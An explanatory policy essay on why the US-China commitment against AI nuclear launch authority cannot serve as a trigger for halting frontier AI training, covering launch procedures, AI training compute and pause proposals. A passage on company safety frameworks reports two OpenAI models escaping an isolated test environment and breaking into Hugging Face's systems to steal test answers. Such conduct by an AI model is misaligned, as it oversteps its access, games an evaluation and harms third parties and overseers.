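# Why a ban on AI nuclear launch authority does not supply a trigger for halting frontier AI training

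## How a nuclear launch is ordered and how a frontier model is trained

The United States and China both hold that no AI system should decide to use a nuclear weapon. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in November 2024, and the Trump administration restated the American commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A more ambitious agreement would have both countries stop training more powerful AI once the technology reached some dangerous point. Could the two governments use the existing agreement to determine when that point has come?

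The existing commitment amounts to a launch ban, under which neither country gives an AI system launch authority, the power to order the use of a nuclear weapon without a human decision. The more ambitious agreement would need a halt trigger, a condition set in advance that obliges the parties to stop frontier training once it is met. Frontier training is the training of AI models at least as capable as the best that exist. Launch orders and training runs happen in different places, under different people.

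### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, advise leaders and transmit a launch order. The American version has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that, according to a companion briefing on launch authority. If a president wants to retaliate before the warheads land, every step from detection to firing has to happen within that time.

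Satellites are the first to detect a missile launch, because their infrared sensors pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to warning centres in Colorado and Nebraska and to the Pentagon. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars can find the missiles in mid-flight, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The American military compares two sources that rely on different physical principles, here infrared light and radar, so that a fault in one type of sensor should show up as a disagreement with the other. This practice, called dual phenomenology, lowers the risk of a false alarm but does not remove it, and a president under pressure might act before the radar data arrives.

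Meanwhile, the warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. If confidence is high, and especially if a crisis is already under way, officials bring the president into an emergency conference. Advisers describe the attack, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, would probably brief the president on the options. These come from a book of prepared strike plans that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Planners can improvise a small strike during a crisis, but they would not have time to plan a large one for entirely new objectives. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the briefing and either choose a strike or wait until the missiles land.

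Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, though officers must refuse it if it is illegal. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

The rest of the process is fast and nearly mechanical. The president reads out a code from a card to prove his identity. The Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews check its codes against those in their safes. Land-based missiles can fire as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them once they are launched. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews, and, as Knight-Boyle points out, the votes of two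 crews are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch.

Software already does much of this work. It processes the satellite data, merges readings from different sensors into one attack assessment, and, in the launch centres, converts the number of a strike plan into targets for individual missiles. Most of these jobs do not need anything like a modern AI model. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, has said that the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in charge. AI in that role is decision support, which means it informs a human decision, for instance by interpreting warning data or ranking options, without making it.

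Far less is public about the Chinese procedure. Authority runs through the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. The Commission has commanded the country's missile forces directly since 1967, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, and when Chinese leaders had to choose between strict control of the missiles and the missiles' chances of surviving an attack, they chose control. Corruption purges have since shrunk the Commission, which had one general left by late October 2026, according to the ABC News report *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Outsiders do not know how many people would have a say in a launch order.

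China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, which gave its leaders more time than an American president would have, but this is changing. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) judges that China probably made progress in 2024 towards "early warning counterstrike", the ability to launch before incoming warheads explode. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and large radars can probably confirm the alert. The same report estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to such a quick response.

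Faster warning gives China the same false-alarm problem that the United States has had since the Cold War, and Chinese researchers seem to want a technical solution. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) surveys Chinese military and technical writing and finds much interest in using machine learning to combine readings from many sensors into a single assessment. A combined assessment can be faster and less noisy than any one sensor, but it can also make it hard for an operator to tell whether two independent instruments detected the missile or only one did, which is what dual phenomenology is meant to establish. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a robust version of that safeguard, though they concede that the system's secrecy rules out high confidence. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation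 itself. One writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials say a human is "in the loop" if a system cannot act until a person authorises the action. The American launch sequence has a human in the loop because the missiles stay in their silos until the president orders a launch. In 2012, the US Department of Defense adopted a more specific wording for weapons in general, under which a human operator must select the particular targets and authorise the attack.

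When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself, but the human supervises it and can stop it. Some air defence batteries have an automatic mode that works this way, tracking and firing at incoming missiles unless the operator intervenes. When a human is out of the loop, no one takes part in the individual decision. A sea mine is an old and simple example, because once laid, it explodes when a passing ship sets off its sensor.

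The launch ban covers more than weapons that, like a sea mine, fire with no human supervising them. It also rules out a system that would order a nuclear strike unless an officer cancelled it within five minutes. Such a system has a human on the loop, but it still has launch authority because the strike goes ahead if the officer does nothing.

### From training run to customer

A frontier model starts out as a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, computers feed the network trillions of fragments of text and code, known as tokens, and have it predict each one from those before it. After every batch, they adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The same parameters come to encode French grammar, organic chemistry and the history of missile warning. The result is a general predictor of text with no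 specific application.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, and a person or an automatic checker scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage accounts for much of a model's ability to follow instructions and carry out long tasks.

The developer, usually a private company, controls both stages. It chooses the data, the size of the network and the date training starts, and it trains the model in data centres that it owns or rents. Governments have some leverage, mainly through chips, electricity and building permits. The eventual customers have very little, and many will not yet have heard of the model.

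Developers test what the model can do and how it behaves during and after training, and governments sometimes take part. In October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum that made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for American developers, as Liang (2024) describes in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The memorandum also gave the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US warhead stockpile, 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The concern behind those tests was proliferation, meaning that a model might help someone obtain a weapon. A test of a model's knowledge would not settle whether the model should have any role in launching one.

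Release is again largely the developer's decision, although China requires companies to register generative AI services before they offer them to the public. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and cut customers off. It can also publish the parameters for anyone to download, after which it cannot practically take them back, or use the model only in-house.

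The last stage is integration into a customer's system. The customer or a contractor connects the model to data, gives it tools, and decides what actions may follow from its output. A bank, for example, might let a model flag suspicious payments for a clerk to review, or let it block them outright. The model's parameters can be identical in both cases. The difference is a permission, set in the surrounding software and the bank's own procedures. Launch authority is also a permission of this kind, and only a government with nuclear weapons can grant it. Customers may also train the model a little further on their own data at this stage, but this usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original run.

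### Measuring a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform, where one operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication. People in the field call this training compute. For pretraining, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

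Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but it is a convenient example because Meta disclosed the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do this, while 16,000 such chips need about ten weeks.

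Using the finished model takes far less computation. Each token it reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so an exchange of 500 tokens, long enough for a short warning assessment, takes around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or one second of computing on that same chip. That is about a hundred-billionth of the training run. Training on this scale requires a very large data centre and a great deal of electricity for weeks, while a single use of the model in a launch decision could run on a few machines in a bunker.

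### Where a rule can act

Governments can intervene at either end of this process. A development ban forbids researching, building, testing or training something, regardless of its intended use. One example would be a law against starting any training run above a certain number of operations. It would bind the few developers who can afford such runs, and it would apply before anyone knew what the model could do or who would buy it. It would prevent harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

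A use ban forbids certain uses of a technology but leaves owning and developing it legal. It binds the customer, from integration onward. The same model can therefore be legal in one office and illegal in another, depending on what the people there have allowed it to do.

The launch ban restricts how AI is used, and it is narrow even for a use ban. It covers only one kind of customer, the part of a government that controls nuclear weapons, and only one step in the launch procedure, the decision between the advice and the authentication codes. Developers could comply fully without changing how they train their models.

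American policy in 2024 combined such a ban with an effort to speed up AI development. A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. Liang notes that agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this one. The memorandum itself promoted American research into leading-edge models and included immigration and energy measures to support it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, introduced it by calling for the United States to deploy AI in national security faster than its rivals.

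## What the United States and China have agreed, and what the words cover

American and Chinese officials have expressed the launch ban in a series of statements since 2022, not in a single document. The statements differ in who made them, how binding they are and which part of the launch sequence they cover, so a government could keep one of these promises and break another.

### From the first promises to Lima

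In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by the US Congress, recommended that the nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also advised the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. The same year, China published a position paper on military AI, which warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage the global strategic balance (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China made a commitment about launch decisions in 2024.

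Western governments acted earlier. In June 2022, Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI. That August, the United States, Britain and France went further in a joint working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. The three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

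The Biden administration repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for the same range of actions. The promise applied to decisions to start or end nuclear use. Neither document is legally binding. A working paper records the intentions of the governments that submit it, and a later president can replace a posture review.

In 2023, the State Department put similar language into its draft of a Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines that any country can endorse. The published version omits the nuclear passage, as Kimball notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Similar language reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a summit on military AI in Seoul. The blueprint calls human control over informing and executing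 nuclear decisions "especially crucial". It is also voluntary, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden met Xi in Lima. Both presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and each government included the commitment in its readout, the summary it issued after the meeting. The statement is unsigned, has no enforcement procedure and is not legally binding, but it is still the closest the two countries have come to a common text. The leaders also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but set no limits on it.

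The sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although the leaders had been discussing it. Taken literally, the sentence rules out handing the decision to use these weapons to any machine, including a mechanical timer.

### After Lima

Congress soon put a version of the principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This American commitment has the strongest legal form, because a president cannot rewrite a statute alone. But "should" is weak wording for a law, and the passage concerns what happens after the president has decided, so it protects the role of the launch crews but does not address software that advises the president.

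In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government wrote that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. This statement of national policy goes beyond Lima by covering non-nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. It does not specify which systems are relevant, and a person can be responsible for a strike without having decided on it, as a commander is for the mistakes of subordinates.

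On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The non-binding resolution urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems remain subject to human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". "Initiate" may cover slightly more than the Lima wording, since a system that proposes a strike before anyone has asked for options could be said to have started the decision. The Assembly also wanted governments to put the principle into practice, but Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, complains that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks with one another on how to do so.

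The Trump administration restated the American position in May 2026, in a national report for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use, but omitted the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". The old wording required a human for every critical action, whereas a government lawyer could argue that the new wording requires only one human somewhere in the flow of information. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence. The conference ended without an agreed outcome document, so the promise remained unilateral.

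### The summits of 2026

Shortly before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

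Beijing confirmed both measures. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) still labels them as AI measures and lists them alongside items on tariff cuts, Iran and the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of the eight items is about human control of weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the summit as bringing no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

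The dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, which Lonergan distinguishes from arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes enforcement or verification, and neither would slow AI development in either country.

Xi did tell Trump during the talks that "AI must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Lonergan thinks the remark echoes Lima, but it is much broader. Chinese officials, she notes, regard AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so Xi could have been thinking of chatbots as much as missiles.

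The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These remarks are the source for what people now call the Shenzhen understanding, and AsiaOne carried them from Reuters in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has no place in the nuclear chain of command, and he did not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is surely a major military action, but he did not explain what else would be.

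The Chinese account is less detailed and does not mention nuclear weapons or military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article includes no reply from Trump. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

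Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, says that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renounce one. That is fair if "formally" means by treaty, because the Lima statement is a political commitment that either government could abandon without breaking the law.

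### Informing, deciding and executing

The statements become easier to compare when set against the three steps of a launch: informing the leader, deciding, and executing the order.

| Statement | Who made it | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Informing and executing | Political commitment |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Informing and executing | National policy |
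| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | United States and others, without China | Informing and executing | Voluntary |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use | Joint political commitment |
| Section 1638, defence act for 2025 | United States | Executing | National law stating a policy |
| Arms control white paper, 2025 | China | "Relevant" weapons, with no step named | National policy |
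| Report to the treaty review, 2026 | United States | Informing and executing | National policy |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | "Major military actions", with no step named | Reported orally |

The American policy of 2022 requires human involvement in actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The Lima statement is narrower because it covers only the decision itself. Suppose a country's software merges all its sensor data into one message, "large attack under way", and sends it to the leader without any officer checking it. If the leader then orders a strike, the country has kept to the Lima statement because a human made the decision. The same arrangement would violate the American policy because no human took part in an action critical to informing the leader.

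Once a leader had ordered a strike, the Lima agreement would also allow software to assign the targets, transmit the codes and fire the missiles from silos with nobody in the launch centres. Section 1638 would rule this out, at least as a matter of policy.

None of the Chinese statements contains the wider American wording. The two countries' commitments overlap only in requiring that humans make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the launch ban consists of that requirement.

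Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of attack than Lima but requires less human control. An officer who can only cancel an automatic strike is "involved" in the decision without controlling it, so if the Shenzhen wording stood alone, a government could argue that such a system was acceptable. Lima requires human control over the decision itself, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that fires by default.

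Neither government has endorsed these interpretations. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about how to apply or enforce the principle. China has not adopted the 2012 American definition of a human in the loop. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia opposed using even the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it.

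### AI that interprets and AI that recommends

American nuclear forces already use AI. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse vast streams of data. He did not say that AI makes any decisions, and the Lima statement does not prohibit using it for analysis.

The simplest case is a program that interprets radar data. It might report, with a level of confidence, that 80 warheads are approaching. The launch ban permits this program regardless of its accuracy, because a human still decides how to respond. The American policy adds a condition, which officers could meet by examining the report and vouching for it before it reaches the president.

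That condition matters because even a very accurate program can mislead. Imagine one that never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. On an ordinary day, let the chance of a real attack be one in a million. If the alarm goes off, the probability that an attack is under way is

P(attack | alarm) ≈ 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

If the chance of an attack on a given day in a severe crisis were one in a thousand, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. To know how much to trust the alarm, the leader needs someone's judgment of how likely an attack was beforehand, as well as the sensor data.

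In September 1983, a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, made a judgement of this kind when his satellite warning system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more. China or the United States could replace an officer like Petrov with software without breaking the launch ban they agreed at Lima, as long as the head of state still made the decision.

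AI that ranks strike options comes closer to making the decision itself. An American president could compare at most a handful of options in the few minutes available. Kimball describes a future in which algorithms devise new strikes during a war and present them as a menu. This would satisfy the launch ban because the president would still choose. But if the program put a large strike at the top and left out the option of waiting, it would have made much of the decision before the president saw the menu.

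The American wording helps only a little here, because a human has taken part in informing the president even if the head of Strategic Command just reads the program's ranking aloud. Kimball wants stricter rules that would prohibit using AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to devise new nuclear strikes once a war has begun, and that would keep AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority. He proposes these additions because he thinks a "human in the loop" does not prevent every kind of accident that AI could cause.

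### Orders given in advance

Leaders can also decide before an attack. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. That gave the decision to other humans, which is compatible with everything Biden and Xi said in Lima.

The Lima statement is harder to apply when a leader delegates the decision to a rule. A president might order in advance that software send the launch order if satellites and radar both detect more than 100 incoming warheads and nobody in the government answers within ten minutes. The president could maintain that a human had made the decision, only earlier, and the statement does not specify when a human must make it. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for a similar situation.

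That reading would make the commitment meaningless. If switching on an automatic weapon counted as the decision to use it, no machine could ever breach the commitment, because somebody always chooses to switch the weapon on. It is more sensible to read "the decision to use" as a decision about a particular attack, made by someone who knows that the attack is happening. The launch ban then covers the standing rule, because once the rule is in force, a machine's output is enough to order a launch. The American promise to keep a human in the loop for executing nuclear decisions "in all cases" supports this reading. China has said nothing so specific, and a Chinese official who preferred the looser reading would not be contradicting any published text.

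### Approval as a formality

Suppose a machine recommends a strike and a human must approve it, but the human approves whatever the machine proposes. The machine has no formal launch authority, and an inspector who read the procedures would find a human in the loop, but that person may not control the decision.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, which reports an experiment where 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% of the same events for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time,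 even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

The experiment shows that an imperfect aid can make people worse at noticing what it misses. It is weaker evidence of how often a general or a president would err, because the participants were not professionals and a wrong answer had no serious consequences.

In a later study closer to military work, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them revise their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that training operators could help, but that a short introductory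 course might increase the bias. These participants were also members of the public working at a screen, and they were not facing a real attack.

Time pressure probably adds to the problem, because an officer who wants to dispute a machine's assessment needs time to find out why it might be wrong, and a nuclear warning leaves very little. The officer may also have nothing to check the assessment against if the same software has already merged the readings from every sensor.

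Whether the launch ban allows an officer to approve a machine's choices automatically depends on what "control" means. The practice is allowed if control requires only that a person approve every strike, but not if that person must understand the situation and be realistically able to refuse. The American definition of 2012 gives some support to the stricter view, since it requires a human to select the targets as well as authorise the attack, and an officer who only approves a machine's choices has not selected them. But the two governments have never agreed on a definition, so the question remains open.

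### Accidents, and the model behind the system

Some dangerous situations fall outside the ban because nobody has given a machine any authority. In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to work out whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). This could happen while both governments were keeping their promise. The incident channel might help if officials on both sides agreed that such an event warranted a call.

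The Pentagon plans to integrate the command systems for its nuclear and conventional forces. Kimball warns that an adversary's cyberattack on the conventional side could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. An AI system might conduct that cyberattack without a human deciding to. The Lima agreement would not cover it, because the attack uses no nuclear weapon. The Shenzhen understanding might, depending on whether the two governments considered the attack a major military action.

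The answer in each of these cases does not depend on how the model was trained, including the size of the training run, or on its test scores. A short program from the 1980s that fires missiles whenever two sensors agree would violate the launch ban, although it involves no machine learning. The most capable model in the world could write the president's briefing without violating the ban. Replacing either with a larger or smaller model might change how often the system is wrong or how readily officers defer to it, and those are good reasons to care which model a military uses. But whether a government has complied depends on who can order a launch and what happens if that person does nothing.

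## What a trigger for halting training must specify

To check its own compliance with the launch ban, a government looks at its chain of command. Under a halt trigger, it would have to look at AI models, including those of foreign companies, and decide whether they had reached a level that the parties fixed in advance. The general rule fits into one sentence:

If the indicator M of any covered model reaches θ, all parties stop training of type T until condition R holds.

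The indicator, M, is the quantity the parties measure, such as a score on a hacking test or the number of operations in a training run. The threshold, θ, is the value of M at which the halt begins. T is the scope of the halt, and R is the condition for resuming training. A working rule also needs an agreed way to measure M and someone with the authority to declare that M has reached θ.

The United States and China could agree on a test of how well a model can do AI research by itself. If any model from a listed company scored 50 or more, both countries would stop all pretraining runs above 10²⁶ operations until a joint panel certified that developers can reliably monitor such models. Leaving out any part of this agreement would give someone a way around it. If it didn't specify how to run the test, a company could lower its model's score by giving the model fewer tools or less time. If nobody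 had the authority to declare that a model had reached the threshold, each government could dispute the other's results. If the scope were vague, companies could stop pretraining and use the same computers for reinforcement learning. Without a condition for resuming, the halt would last until one country lost patience and resumed training.

### Halting on signature

Some researchers want an unconditional halt, which needs no trigger because the parties stop training as soon as the agreement takes effect, whatever AI models can do at the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such a halt for a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute is a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter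 than humans at every mental task, until someone knows how to do it safely.

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The 2024 training run of Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as many operations as the draft would allow.

The number 10²⁴ defines which training must stop, so it belongs to T. It is not the θ of a halt trigger, because developers passed that level years ago and the halt does not depend on anyone reaching it. Scher and colleagues set the number well below the frontier because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. They also expect any fixed limit to weaken over time, since better algorithms and data make a model trained with the same number of operations more capable. The draft therefore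 also restricts some AI research and lets the parties change the numbers.

The condition for resuming is much less exact. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement from late 2025 whose tens of thousands of signatories want "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" before anyone proceeds. A government could not tell from this how many scientists must agree or who would count them. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, so training would presumably resume when both countries wanted it to.

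An unconditional halt spares the parties an argument over whether the dangerous moment has come. But if that moment is further away than the drafters fear, everyone gives up the benefits of better models for nothing, a loss that Scher and colleagues acknowledge and accept. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That is a kind of halt trigger, but the indicator is Anthropic's own opinion, and nobody else would have to stop.

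### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Compute is a convenient indicator because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can refuse permission without arguing about how the model will behave. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, for example whether it can break into a protected network unaided. Such a threshold is closer to what people fear, but no one can test the model until the developer has at least partly trained it.

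The link between compute and ability is loose and has become looser. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws around the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation for each answer. He thought pretraining might stop yielding gains. Pretraining has kept improving, but he was right that companies had found another route to more capable models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove the cause, but a trigger that counted only pretraining operations could easily have missed the change.

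Several AI companies have written capability thresholds into their safety frameworks. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest risk tier, "critical", until it can build better controls. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

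Several outside experts thought the models might have crossed the critical threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's own rule had required the pause, or what conditions would have to be met before training resumed. Under the framework, OpenAI chooses the tests and judges the results, and no competitor has to stop when it does.

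Chinese frameworks have a similar form. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published one in 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. A developer with a model in the red zone should suspend development, deployment or both. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, joined American developers at the 2024 Seoul summit in pledging not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below set thresholds. Each company was to define its own thresholds, so a Chinese and an American developer could both honour the pledge and stop at very different levels of risk.

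An outside judge would help only if they could see the evidence and explain it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic understandably wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. Even the people who had seen the redacted evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. A Chinese official would have little reason to stop a training run in Beijing because of such a report.

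The capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

### Promises to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow development deliberately. A trigger for halting training would be one of those tools.

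In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to working for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". He wrote that the company's framework already requires it to stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard, but he gave no indicator or threshold for the shared standards.

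*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: independent evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators could do some of the measuring and judging that a halt trigger needs, but Amodei did not propose such a trigger, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

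His November essay is more specific. It proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. A qualified government agency could lengthen the period. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever better models without human involvement. The trigger is the arrival of a much better model, and the resumption condition is the clearest of any of these proposals because it is a date. But the company can keep training throughout, since the waiting period restricts only one use of the new model.

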